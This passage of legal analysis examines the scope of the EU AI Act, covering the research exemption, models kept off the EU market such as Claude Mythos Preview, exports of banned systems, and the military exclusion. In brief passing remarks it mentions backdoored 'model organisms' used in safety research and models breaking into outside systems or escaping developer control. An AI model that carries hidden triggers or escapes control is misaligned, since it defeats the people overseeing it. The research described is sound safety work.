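Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, "including their output", that are "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research and ...". Unlike Article 2(8), it can cover finished AI in daily use, for as long as that use lasts.

Pistillo takes "specifically" to mean that the developer made the AI for that one purpose, and "sole" to rule out any other. Both the development and the use have to meet this test. To show how strict it is, Meszaros and colleagues give the example of a university that buys a company's software for diagnosing lung cancer and uses it only in research. The software is not exempt, because the company did not develop it solely for research. They are less sure about a team that starts building a system for patients but decides halfway to finish it for research only. Under the Act's wording,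 that system does not seem to be exempt, but Meszaros and colleagues find this result illogical.

Heron meets neither condition, because the company trained it for many tasks and uses it for several. The company might instead put Heron inside a system built purely for a scientific project. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo suggests that "or" might let the system qualify even though the model does not, but another chapter of the same legal commentary disagrees. Even if the system qualified, the company would gain little, because the duties it most wants to avoid apply to the model.

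It is less clear whether Article 2(6) exempts a model that the company trains solely to do AI research. The Act does not define "scientific research and development", and Pistillo thinks the phrase may refer to scientific projects in general and not to AI research at all. His main argument is that recital 25 treats "product-oriented research, testing and development" separately from scientific research. The Act exempts product-oriented research only until the resulting AI reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo infers that a tool for such research is not a tool for scientific research, and that Article 2(6) therefore does not exempt it.

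This inference is weaker than it looks, because product-oriented research in recital 25 means research *on* an AI system or model, while Article 2(6) concerns research done *with* one. A temporary exemption for work on a future product does not show that the tools used in that work are unscientific. The company could also cite recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which counts technological development, applied research and privately funded research as scientific.

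The company must still show that research is the model's "sole purpose". If it uses the model's results to build its next product, the model also has a commercial purpose, however scientific the work is. This is a firmer reason to refuse the exemption because it doesn't require deciding what counts as science.

### An analogy from chemicals law

Pistillo nevertheless looks for a boundary between science and product development, and finds a model in REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research and development as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. It exempts this work from some of its obligations and restrictions, and has a separate category for research "related to product development or the further development of a substance".

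In its guidance, the European Chemicals Agency gives small-scale laboratory experiments and quality checks as examples of scientific research. Its examples of product research include scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or a full-size factory. The agency considers conditions controlled if the laboratory limits the exposure of people and the environment to the substance, for instance by letting only qualified staff handle it and by collecting the waste. Pistillo takes two criteria from this guidance, the scale of the research and its purpose.

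Interpretability experiments, which try to work out what computations take place inside a neural network, do well on both. In one of Pistillo's examples, OpenAI trained models similar in design to GPT-2, a badly outdated language model, and forced most of their internal weights to zero so that the remaining computations would be easier to tell apart. Such models are small and have little immediate use in a product. Pistillo also includes "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Some researchers, for example, gave models a hidden trigger for bad behaviour and checked whether safety training removed it.

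AI that automates AI research does badly on both. A system that plans experiments, writes training code and runs it across a large computing cluster resembles the pilot plant more than the test tube, and the company runs it to improve its products. Pistillo classes work on using graphics processors more efficiently, and on training methods that fix weaknesses in current systems, as product-oriented.

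The criterion of scale does not carry over well. As Pistillo notes, the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, is enormous, and nobody would call it product development. The GDPR does not mention scale in describing scientific research. A one-tonne limit also makes sense for a hazardous substance because the danger usually grows with the amount, but a single copy of a capable model might do more harm than a thousand copies of a weak one.

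Purpose is a better criterion but hard to apply in advance. Pistillo imagines an AI system that works out a new way for models to learn, which its developer then adopts for its next generation of products. The research may have been purely scientific when the system did it. Interpretability research could also start as science and later be used to improve products, since a method that explains why a model makes a mistake may help the company correct it.

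Controlled conditions may be the most useful part of the analogy. Pistillo suggests that the law may regulate laboratory research less because an accident there would do less damage. That reasoning makes sense for AI too. A small model on an isolated machine can do little harm, while an agent that can change the company's code and reach the internet is not contained, whether its purpose is scientific or commercial. But Article 2(6) does not mention containment, and the legislators defined research in REACH but not in the AI Act. Pistillo calls the chemicals rules only an initial point of reference. They help explain why someone might treat interpretability and automated AI research differently, but a court would be free to ignore them.

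### Why the law might leave laboratories alone

Policy reasons also support the narrow reading. Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom of science, and recital 25 contains a commitment not to undermine research. According to Wernick and Meding, scholars criticised early drafts of the Act for lacking research exemptions, which were added during the negotiations. One could argue that courts should read the exemptions generously because legislators added them deliberately. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act protects the freedom of science through the exemptions, so this freedom does not extend them to activities they leave out.

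Others might object that product law deals with finished products and should not supervise laboratories. Wernick and Meding reply that the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, that it imposes duties on users as well as makers, and that an AI system may keep changing after deployment, so it may be impossible to tell when it is finished. A model that does the staff's daily work is also more like a factory machine than a laboratory sample, and other laws apply to factory machines.

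A more practical argument is legal certainty. A company can tell fairly easily whether it has duties under the Act if they start only on release. If they start at some point during internal use, lawyers have to decide when a test becomes a deployment and when research becomes product development. Wernick and Meding worry that researchers lack the time, budget and expertise for this, and that legal departments will be cautious. Bizzaro and Napolitano fear "compliance-driven research", in which teams avoid difficult or sensitive questions. Meszaros and colleagues warn that strict enforcement could push research into countries with looser rules. In its Digital Omnibus proposal of late 2025, the European Commission acknowledged that it needed to issue guidelines on Articles 2(6) and 2(8), though Wernick and Meding say it mainly had medical AI in mind.

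These scholars, however, are concerned largely with universities and researchers who want to share their work. They are not defending an AI company's right to use its best model in private. Wernick and Meding mainly complain that publishing a model alongside a scientific paper may count as placing it on the market, even if it is free to download, and so end the protection. They also insist that companies should not be able to use the research exceptions to escape their duties.

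Under the narrow reading, a doctoral student who posts a model online so that others can check her findings may take on duties, while a company that keeps a far more capable model to itself has none. That may be acceptable in a law about markets, but it is harder to defend as a way of protecting science, which depends on publishing results.

### How the exclusions blur

The exclusions depend on facts that are hard to check. Meszaros and colleagues point out that a developer's purpose can change over time and that the original purpose is difficult to prove. EU law has no common definition of scientific research. Some public funders require universities to work with companies from the start, which makes the "sole purpose" test hard to apply even to honest researchers. If a research model turns out to be commercially valuable, it is unclear whether it loses its exemption from that day on or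 from the beginning. Bizzaro and Napolitano ask whether someone would then have to check a trained model all the way back to its origin, which they consider impossible in practice.

This problem is worse at large AI companies because they have research units that publish papers much as academics do. Wernick and Meding report that some commentators would treat the work of a unit such as Google Health as scientific research under certain circumstances. If a research unit uses the same internal assistant as the team training the company's next commercial model, the assistant has no single purpose.

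A less honest developer could exploit this by labelling a project as research, putting off the costs of compliance and commercialising the result later. Meszaros and colleagues describe more elaborate tricks. A developer might feed small amounts of live data into what it calls a simulation. It might split a diagnostic product into three systems and seek approval to test only the harmless one that prepares the images, while the two that make the diagnoses officially stay in the laboratory but still benefit from the real-world data. Or a Belgian company might pay an Indian one to test its model on patients in India.

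They think such tricks would probably fail, because they read the Act as applying to any system that affects people in the EU. That reading goes somewhat further than the text, which for foreign providers and deployers depends on where people use the system's output. It also offers little help against a company that mislabels an internal research agent. A hospital may notice if a patient's scan goes through an unapproved system, since the patient is affected directly, but if an agent in California speeds up the design of a model that Europeans will use a year later, nobody in Europe is likely to find out how the company classified the agent.

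### Four cases under both readings

None of the models in the table is on sale in Europe, and all except the one for interpretability are above the compute threshold for systemic risk. In the narrow reading, the company concedes that the Act can cover internal systems but denies that it covers internal models. The broad reading is Pistillo's, which relies on recital 97 to cover models.

The two readings differ on Paris and on account screening. Screening accounts is not research, so none of the research exclusions applies. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't apply either, because a model that can get a user suspended affects people's rights. The company can then argue only that it never supplied the model to anyone.

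| Case | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in Paris use a coding agent | The agent is in service in the EU but has few duties. The model inside it has none. | The agent and the model are both covered, and the duties for systemic risk apply. |
| Staff use a research agent only in California | Outside the Act. | Outside the Act unless people in the EU use its results. Even then, probably only the rules for systems apply. |
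| Researchers train a small model for an interpretability study | Outside the Act. | Also outside, under Article 2(6), as long as they use it for nothing else. Publishing it could change that. |
| An internal model screens European users' accounts | The rules for systems can apply, because people in the EU feel the effect of its decisions. The duties for models do not. | Both sets of rules apply if the screening system is in service in the EU. If it runs only abroad, the duties for the model are less certain. |

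## Models released only outside Europe, and European systems sold abroad

A developer can try to avoid the AI Act's duties for models by not selling in Europe, but its customers may still build the model into products that they sell to Europeans.

### When a customer brings the model to Europe

Suppose the company behind Heron sells access to it only in the United States. A software firm in Boston uses Heron to build an assistant that answers tax questions, and a year later starts selling the assistant to accountants in Lyon. The Boston firm is the provider of the assistant, which is an AI system, but it is less clear who is responsible for Heron under the Act.

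Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, Heron counts as placed on the Union market once the assistant goes on sale there. The developer is then normally Heron's provider, even though it has never sold anything in Europe. It avoids this role only if it has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use on the Union market, including its integration into systems intended for that market. The Boston firm then becomes the provider of both the assistant and the model.

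If Heron's sign-up page rejects European addresses but the contract with the Boston firm does not mention Europe, that is probably not a clear exclusion, because nothing stops an American customer from selling on to Europeans. The developer would then have both tiers of duties for Heron from the day the assistant goes on sale in Lyon, perhaps without knowing about the sale. It should have appointed a representative in the EU by then.

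If the contract forbids any use of Heron in products for Europe, but the Boston firm overlooks the clause and uses it in one anyway, the Boston firm has all the duties for Heron under the Act and the developer has none. A cautious developer will therefore put such a clause in every contract. The Commission does not explain what happens if the developer learns that a customer is ignoring the clause but keeps collecting the fees, though it would be hard to call the exclusion unequivocal in that case.

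The legal basis for this is weak. To be a provider under the Act, a company must develop a model or commission it, and the Boston firm did neither for Heron. Heron's developer did not bring it to Europe. The sentence in recital 97 about integration concerns a company that builds its own model into its own system, so it does not cover this case. The Commission relies on the aim that models used in the Union should comply, and a court might find that insufficient. Heron would then have no provider, and only the rules for the assistant would apply.

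### Whether the Boston firm could meet the duties alone

A firm that becomes Heron's provider by accident has to document and test a model it didn't train. How much of this it can do depends on whether it uses Heron over the internet through an API or has its own copy of the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

| Duty | With API access | With a copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|
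| Document the training and publish a summary of the content used | Only what the developer has disclosed | Only what the developer has disclosed |
| Tell the Commission how much compute the training took | A rough estimate at best | A somewhat better estimate |
| Evaluate the model and try to make it misbehave | Partly, within the developer's terms and filters | Yes, with enough expertise and computing power |
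| Reduce systemic risks | Only within the tax assistant | Only in its own copy |
| Protect the model against theft | No | Only its own copy |
| Report serious incidents | Those it learns of from its own customers | Those it learns of from its own customers |

The Boston firm would need the developer's help with most of this, but the Act does not require the developer to give it. The Act requires a model's provider to inform companies that build on the model, and the Boston firm is now the provider. It would have to ask the developer for confidential information after breaking their contract.

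Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has duties only for the modification. Companies that modify a model can also use a substitute threshold if they cannot find out how much compute the original training took. The guidelines offer no similar relief to a company that only integrates a model whose developer has excluded Europe.

The rule therefore works more as a ban than as a transfer of duties, because a firm that cannot document Heron cannot lawfully sell a product containing it in Europe. That fits the Commission's aim, but it puts the legal risk on the company that knows least about the model, while the company that could test Heron properly has no duty to do so.

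### Output that Europeans use

The Act can apply even to a system that isn't sold in Europe, because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union. According to Recital 22, this is meant to prevent European companies from getting around the Act by hiring a firm abroad to run a high-risk system for them. For example, an employer in Brussels might pay a firm in Chicago to rank its job applicants. The recital also refers to output that is *intended* for use in the Union, so a report that an American client happens to forward to a colleague in Belgium would probably not count.

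The Chicago firm would come under the rules for high-risk systems once they apply in December 2027. A consultancy that used Heron to write a market forecast for a Belgian client would have hardly any duties. Heron's developer would not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities in either case, because the output rule does not mention models.

This is probably because the output rule was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, while the chapter on general-purpose models was added later. Kaminski (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, describes that chapter as a departure from the framework of the rest of the Act. There is also a practical reason not to extend the rule to general-purpose models. People use them to write so many emails, programs and reports that some output of almost every model will end up in Europe, so the rule would put nearly every such model in the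 world under the Act.

The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, considers it unclear whether the AI Act would cover a model that is blocked in Europe but used to hack European computers. The attack code is output used against a target in the Union, but the developer never intended that use, and an attacker is unlikely to take the Act into account. Even if the output rule did apply, only the Act's rules for systems would apply.

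### Downloads, cloud services and late releases

If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, including people in Europe, the provider is the developer, not the website that hosts the file. A developer in China that posts a model above the compute threshold for worldwide download therefore has the same duties as one in Paris, and the open-source exception does not apply.

Some developers try to exclude Europe through their licences. In 2024 Meta refused to license the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models to people living in the EU or companies based there, but it let Europeans use products that contained them. Under the Commission's later test, this would hardly be a clear exclusion, because an American company could still build the model into a product for Europe. A stricter licence could pass the test, though anyone in Europe could still download a copy from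 elsewhere.

Enforcement is the main difficulty with downloads. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, uses the Chinese company DeepSeek as its example. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in early 2025, but people could still download the model's weights, including from the American platform Hugging Face. CEPS concludes that the Act's rules already apply to foreign developers, and that the problem is that anyone can copy the file across borders.

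Access through a cloud company is easier to control. If the developer or the cloud company offers a model to customers in Munich, it is supplying the model on the Union market wherever the model runs, even in a data centre in Virginia. A student in Ghent who disguises her location to get past a block is in a different position, because nobody offered her the model.

A developer gets less relief from the Act by delaying a European release than by never releasing there. If the company sells Heron in America in March and plans to sell it in Europe in September, then under the Commission's view of the model lifecycle it must already assess and reduce systemic risks in March. If it has no European plans in March and changes its mind in August, it must meet the duties by the European launch, but it is unclear what it should have done before then. A company that might want to sell in Europe later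 therefore has a reason not to put its plans in writing.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The question became urgent in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic decided a public release would be too dangerous. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations so that they could repair their own software first.

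The model does not seem to have been on the EU market in April. The Commission said on 17 April that Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, according to Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* summarises a Politico interview in which Laura Caroli, who worked on drafting the AI Act, said this was why the EU had been sidelined. The cloud company AWS offered the model to approved organisations from a single region in Virginia, according to its *Claude Mythos Preview*, but this shows only where the model ran.

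Even then, it was somewhat unclear whether Mythos Preview had been placed on the Union market. The first partners included Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, which have staff and customers across Europe. If one of them built the model into a code scanner and put the scanner into service for its engineers in Dublin, the model would count as placed on the Union market under the Commission's rule on integration. Whether Anthropic or the partner was then the provider would depend on the terms in their contract about Europe.

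The position changed in June, when Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, without naming the countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that the Financial Times, citing one person familiar with the matter, listed France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Belgium and Sweden among them. If that is right, Anthropic supplied the model to organisations in the EU. The definition of placing on the market requires neither a minimum number of customers nor an offer to the public.

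Although Anthropic called the model a preview, by June its use looked like ordinary use of a finished tool. The partners in Project Glasswing had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, and many were using it to write the fixes. Anthropic could argue that a preview is a test. CMS thought in April that the company could probably rely on the pre-market exclusion, and that the project probably did not count as testing in real-world conditions. That view was more plausible in the project's first weeks.

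Neither Anthropic nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether Mythos Preview was ever "placed on the market" in the legal sense. If the Financial Times's source was correct, it probably was from June. For the months before, the Commission could still rely on the lifecycle argument, because Anthropic said it wanted to release models with similar abilities to the general public. However, *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) makes this argument only for a model that its developer plans to deploy in Europe, and a plan to release a comparable model might not be enough.

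### What access EU bodies received

The AI Office talked to Anthropic in the spring but did not get to use Mythos Preview. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the office's director, Lucilla Sioli, confirmed this to a European Parliament committee on 6 May. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a rival model a few days later. The British government's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos Preview and published its results within a week of the model's announcement.

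Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would join Anthropic's Project Glasswing, making it the first EU body to be offered access to Mythos. The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco, kept their access to the Mythos preview. On 1 July, the Commission said that ENISA's invitation had not yet led to "effective access", as quoted in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

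By 10 September ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). That is a later model than the preview. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that neither Anthropic nor the Commission had specified which version of the model's safeguards ENISA was testing. The version matters because a model with its safeguards on may refuse the tasks that a tester wants to measure. ENISA has no power to enforce the AI Act, although it supports the part of the Commission that does.

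Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the Commission's new powers began in August 2026, it would make sure to get access to Mythos "if needed". Sioli told the Parliament that Anthropic would then come under her office's jurisdiction to operate in the EU. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, wrote to a member of the Parliament that complying with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become mandatory.

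None of them claimed that these powers cover a model whose developer keeps it off the EU market. Sioli's remark could have referred only to the models that Anthropic already sold in Europe. In April, Regnier had said that Anthropic had a duty to assess risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", but he based this on the Code of Practice, which Anthropic had signed voluntarily. CMS notes that the Commission could also designate Mythos as a model with systemic risk, apparently without evaluating it first, but doubts that this would be productive. A designation would determine which duties apply to a provider of Mythos, but it would not settle whether Mythos has a provider on the EU market.

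### European systems sold only abroad

The reverse case is a system that a European company develops at home and sells only outside the EU. Point (a) covers providers that supply the Union market, wherever they are based, so it does not apply to this company. Point (c) covers only companies based outside the EU. A French firm could therefore develop a social scoring system that the Act bans in Europe and sell it to a government on another continent.

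Whether the ban applies to the firm could depend on who operates the software, even though the effect on people with bad scores would be the same. If the foreign ministry runs it, the ministry is the deployer, and the Act does not apply to the ministry. If the firm's own staff in Paris calculate the scores, the firm is arguably a deployer located in the EU, and the ban covers using such systems as well as selling them.

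Amnesty International reported in 2020 that companies in France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold Chinese public bodies surveillance technology, including face recognition software and a program that reads emotions from facial expressions. Amnesty and other civil society groups then campaigned for the AI Act to prohibit the export of any system that it banned within the EU.

The European Parliament's June 2023 negotiating position would have applied the Act to EU-based providers that sold banned systems outside the Union. The Parliament and the member states reached a deal that December, and the final text omits this provision. Amnesty called the result a double standard because it lets European companies profit abroad from practices that the EU considers incompatible with human rights.

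EU export controls fill part of the gap. Under a 2021 regulation, exporters need a licence for listed surveillance tools, and sometimes for unlisted ones if they know the buyer may use them for repression. But the regulation concerns tools designed for covert surveillance, so it may not cover a program that ranks citizens using government records, or a camera that everyone can see.

One defense of leaving an export ban out of the AI Act is that such decisions belong in export law, where officials consider the buyer and the country. A ban in the Act would apply to every buyer, but that seems consistent with the Act's existing bans on these practices in Europe, which apply to all users. A better objection is that foreign competitors would supply the same systems. That may be true, but it is an argument against almost any export control.

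### Whether a market law should stop at the market

The case for a territorial limit starts from respect for other states. If Texans want to buy a model that no European may use, it is not obvious why the European Commission should set the conditions. CEPS complained that the US government took Fable 5 offline worldwide without giving Europeans a say. Americans could complain just as fairly if the Commission restricted a model sold only in the United States.

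The other reason is that the AI Office cannot easily inspect a company in another country or collect a fine from one with no European business. This reason is weaker for companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which already sell other models in Europe and risk fines based on worldwide turnover. It is strongest for a foreign developer that publishes its weights and earns nothing in the EU, because such a developer may ignore the Act even when it clearly applies.

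Those who want the law to reach further point out that the risks do not depend on where a company sells its model. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the British institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A criminal in Ohio with access to such a model could attack a hospital in Ghent. A model that escaped its developer's control would not be confined to the countries where it was on sale, and models have already broken into outside systems during tests. Refusing to sell in Europe may also make Europeans less safe if it keeps a good defensive tool from the hospital's engineers.

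The Act partly reflects this view, since it defines systemic risk by its effects on the Union. EU competition law goes further. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the Court of Justice accepted that competition rules can apply to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. So a law for the European market can cover some conduct outside it. But a similar test for AI would be harder to meet, because the harm from a model sold only in America usually depends on what a third party later does with it.

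The Mythos Preview case gives some support to both sides. Britain tested the model within days, though no law required Anthropic to cooperate, so the EU's main problem was not a lack of legal reach. Farrell answers that the British approach depends entirely on developers' goodwill. A less cooperative company could have refused, and neither Britain nor the EU would have had a clear right to insist.

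The case for extending the Act's reach is most convincing for disclosure rules. Requiring a developer that does business in Europe to disclose what a model can do would affect American customers little, whereas restricting the model's sale in America would affect them a great deal. An export ban differs from both because it would protect people outside the EU from harm that might never reach Europe. But it would bind only companies in Europe, so respect for other countries is a weaker objection to it than to rules for models sold in America.

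## Military and national security uses: the case for the exclusion and the case against it

The AI Act does not apply to Heron in Texas because of where its customers are. It also does not apply to a targeting system that a German arms company sells to the German army, because the system's use is military, even though the seller, the buyer and the software are all in the EU. Legislators explicitly wrote this exclusion into Article 2, but people disagree about how wide it is and whether it should be there.

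### What Article 2(3) excludes

Under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. It also exempts AI systems to the extent that they are marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Systems that stay outside the EU are exempt too if people in the EU use their output only for those purposes. An American company can therefore analyse satellite images for the Polish army without coming under the Act.

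The exclusion's terms "exclusively" and "in so far" are hard to reconcile. If a system has to be exclusively military, a single civilian customer would seem to end the exemption, but "in so far" suggests that the same system can be exempt in one use and covered in another. The Act's *Recital 24*, which explains the exclusion, omits "exclusively" and addresses the problem by treating suppliers and users separately. A company that offers a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but an army that buys the system can still use it for military purposes without complying.

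The exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it depends on the purpose, not on who pursues it. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a private operator that an intelligence agency hires to identify people in real time by their faces or other physical features. The Act largely forbids the police to do this in public places, but it does not stop the contractor from doing it for the agency.

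The same words can also bring the armed forces' systems under the Act. A defence ministry that used software to rank applicants for civilian office jobs would struggle to call that a military purpose. In the Commission's view, the Act also covers Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, even though much of their work concerns security. The guidelines formally concern only the banned practices, but it is hard to see why Article 2(3) would mean something else for the rest of the Act.

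### The case for leaving defence to the member states

The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only systems for military purposes. Later that year, national governments extended the exclusion to national security. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) recounts this in *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper it wrote to oppose the change while the Act was under negotiation.

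The governments' main argument was that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and that a law about the internal market cannot take that responsibility away. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, do not think the Treaty required the exclusion, but suspect that the Commission wanted to avoid lawsuits from member states.

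This argument is stronger for what armies and secret services do than for what companies sell them. The EU already has directives on defence procurement and on moving defence products between member states, and the European Commission's *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025) proposed to simplify both. So the treaties allow some market rules on military goods. A member state can depart from such rules to protect its essential security interests, but its government has to invoke that exception, and Article 2(3) removes the need to do so.

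Recital 24 also states that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This argument has some merit. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reduce risks to health and safety, which the designer of a guided missile cannot sensibly promise to do. The law needs to govern whom the missile kills and in what circumstances. The law of war has rules on this, but the AI Act has none.

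Secrecy and speed are two further arguments for the exclusion. The Act's rules for high-risk systems involve technical files, inspections and an EU database, which are awkward for a system whose existence is secret. Cheverton (2025) warns in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* that even registering the ordinary models behind military tools could help an enemy who got into the register. Cheverton wrote the paper for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, with sponsorship from the AI company PrimerAI. On speed, the Commission argued in its 2025 proposal that EU rules "adopted in peacetime" do not fully suit a continent that has to rearm. It cited intelligence assessments that Russia could test NATO's mutual defence guarantee within three to five years. The Commission was discussing EU law in general, but a drone maker that updates its software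 every few weeks could make the same argument about conformity assessment.

Defenders of the exclusion also argue that other rules still constrain military AI. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) cites Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who points to procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. Constantino and van der Linden point out that the Netherlands' 2017 law on its secret services requires accurate data and trustworthy algorithmic models, which is close to what the AI Act would require. They are less reassured about countries whose secret services have a record of abuse.

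Some people on the defence side think the exclusion protects too little. In *The EU AI Act could hurt military innovation in Europe*, Greene (2024) expects the Act to affect the development of military systems despite the exclusion, because so much of the technology also has civilian uses.

### What international law requires of military AI

The reply that international law already covers military AI holds only if that law is adequate. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, consists mainly of the Hague Regulations of 1907, the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols. These treaties don't mention AI, but their rules apply to any weapon. An attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid causing harm to civilians that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. A commander has the same duties when software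 supplies the list of targets.

However, these rules govern attacks and contain little about how to build the software. They do not require a developer to document its training data or to protect a model against theft. The law of war also applies only in armed conflict, so it does not cover an intelligence service that scans its own citizens' messages in peacetime. Article 2(3) exempts that use as well. For such uses, Recital 24 relies instead on "specific national rules", which differ from country to country.

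Enforcement is poor even where the rules are clear. Constantino and van der Linden note that it comes years after the event, if at all, and that AI makes it harder to work out who was responsible.

The closest thing to a safety test before release is the weapons review in Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol of 1977, which all EU member states have ratified. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. But the state conducts the review itself, chooses the method, and need not publish the result. The article is also hard to apply to software. A program that recommends targets without firing at them may or may not be a "means of warfare", and a chatbot that drafts supply orders surely isn't. The article also doesn't specify how much a model has to change before the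 state must review it again.

*EPMwDC Case, Comparative, and Content analysis*, from Mykolas Romeris University in Vilnius, lists NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. "Governability" means roughly that people can notice when a system goes wrong and switch it off. As engineering goals, the principles overlap a good deal with the AI Act, but they are much weaker as law because they are political commitments that no court enforces, and four EU members (Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta) are not in NATO.

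In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI that might have filled the gap, but it excludes national defence. It also lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights. Constantino and van der Linden discuss a December 2023 draft that would have limited this exemption to "essential" security interests, but the final text omits that word.

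Human rights law still applies to the national security uses of AI that the AI Act excludes. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou points out that the European Convention on Human Rights has no such exclusion, so EU states remain liable if they use AI in ways that violate it. A person whom an intelligence service wrongly put under surveillance could take the state to court, but only if she found out about the surveillance.

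International law is therefore a fair answer to concerns about the decision to attack. It offers only some principles and a review that states conduct themselves to address the reliability and security of the software. People under surveillance at home have a legal remedy, but they can use it only if they know they are being watched.

### What the critics object to

The AI Act does not define national security. The Commission's guidelines use the Court of Justice's definition, which refers to "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society" and includes preventing terrorism. Under the guidelines, road safety and the administration of justice do not count as national security.

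National security is hard to distinguish from public security, which is the job of the police and falls under the Act. EU law describes public security in almost the same terms, as protection against serious threats to society's fundamental interests. The Court separates the two by how serious and specific the threat is. As Vogiatzoglou explains it, a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, whereas public security concerns the general and permanent risk of crime and unrest. A judge may be able to apply this test to a particular operation, but a company designing software can't, because it doesn't know what threats its customers will face. ECNL makes the same point with the example of a developer that would supply the same tool for investigating a drug gang and a bomb threat.

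"Military purposes" is not much clearer. ECNL asked whether soldiers who use facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission have a military purpose, and whether the answer changes if civilians on the same mission use it. The final recital does not mention peacekeeping, but it treats humanitarian purposes as non-military, so the Act would seem to apply when soldiers use a system to hand out aid after an earthquake.

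A vague exclusion matters more when it removes a ban. ECNL warned that governments could "resuscitate" forbidden systems by invoking national security, and the Commission's example of the hired contractor shows that this is at least partly true. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* mentions that human rights groups worry police forces will use the exclusion to get around the bans. ECNL's main precedent is Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sold for national security. Governments also used it for supposed law enforcement, with widespread abuses. The example is imperfect because it is doubtful whether phone-hacking software is an AI system, but it does show how far governments can stretch the national security label.

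The other main complaint is that military technology spreads to civilian use. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that authorities routinely use tools for detecting terrorists against street activists. Developers may have trained such tools on classified data, or on data collected without consent. Ajanovic argues that checking a tool only when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer examine how the developer collected the data or what it assumed about the people in it. He would rather have bans and safeguards within the military.

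Constantino and van der Linden worry about errors within the secret services. In their example, an AI tool that searches public sources flags the wrong person, the service obtains a warrant, and an innocent man ends up under surveillance and perhaps in court.

It is less clear how much the AI Act would help any of these people. ECNL itself called the Act's requirements "very basic", meaning that armies could easily comply, but a defender of the exclusion can use the same words to argue that applying the Act to them isn't worthwhile. The Act has no rule against autonomous weapons, and it gives even the police several exceptions. Its bans would make the largest difference. Without the exclusion, an intelligence service could no longer freely scan faces in a railway station, but a maker of armed drones would mostly just have to do paperwork.

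### How EU judges have treated national security claims

In October 2020, in *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice ruled on French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep records of everybody's communications and locations. The governments argued that the laws fell outside EU law because they served national security. The Court rejected this argument, holding that a national measure does not escape EU law merely because its purpose is to protect national security.

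The Court distinguished between what a state does itself and what it makes companies do. If an intelligence service intercepts calls with its own equipment, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights apply. If the state orders a phone company to store the data, EU privacy law applies to the company, and the state has to justify the order. The Court accepted blanket storage only in response to a serious threat that is genuine and either present or foreseeable, for a limited time, and with review by a court or an independent body.

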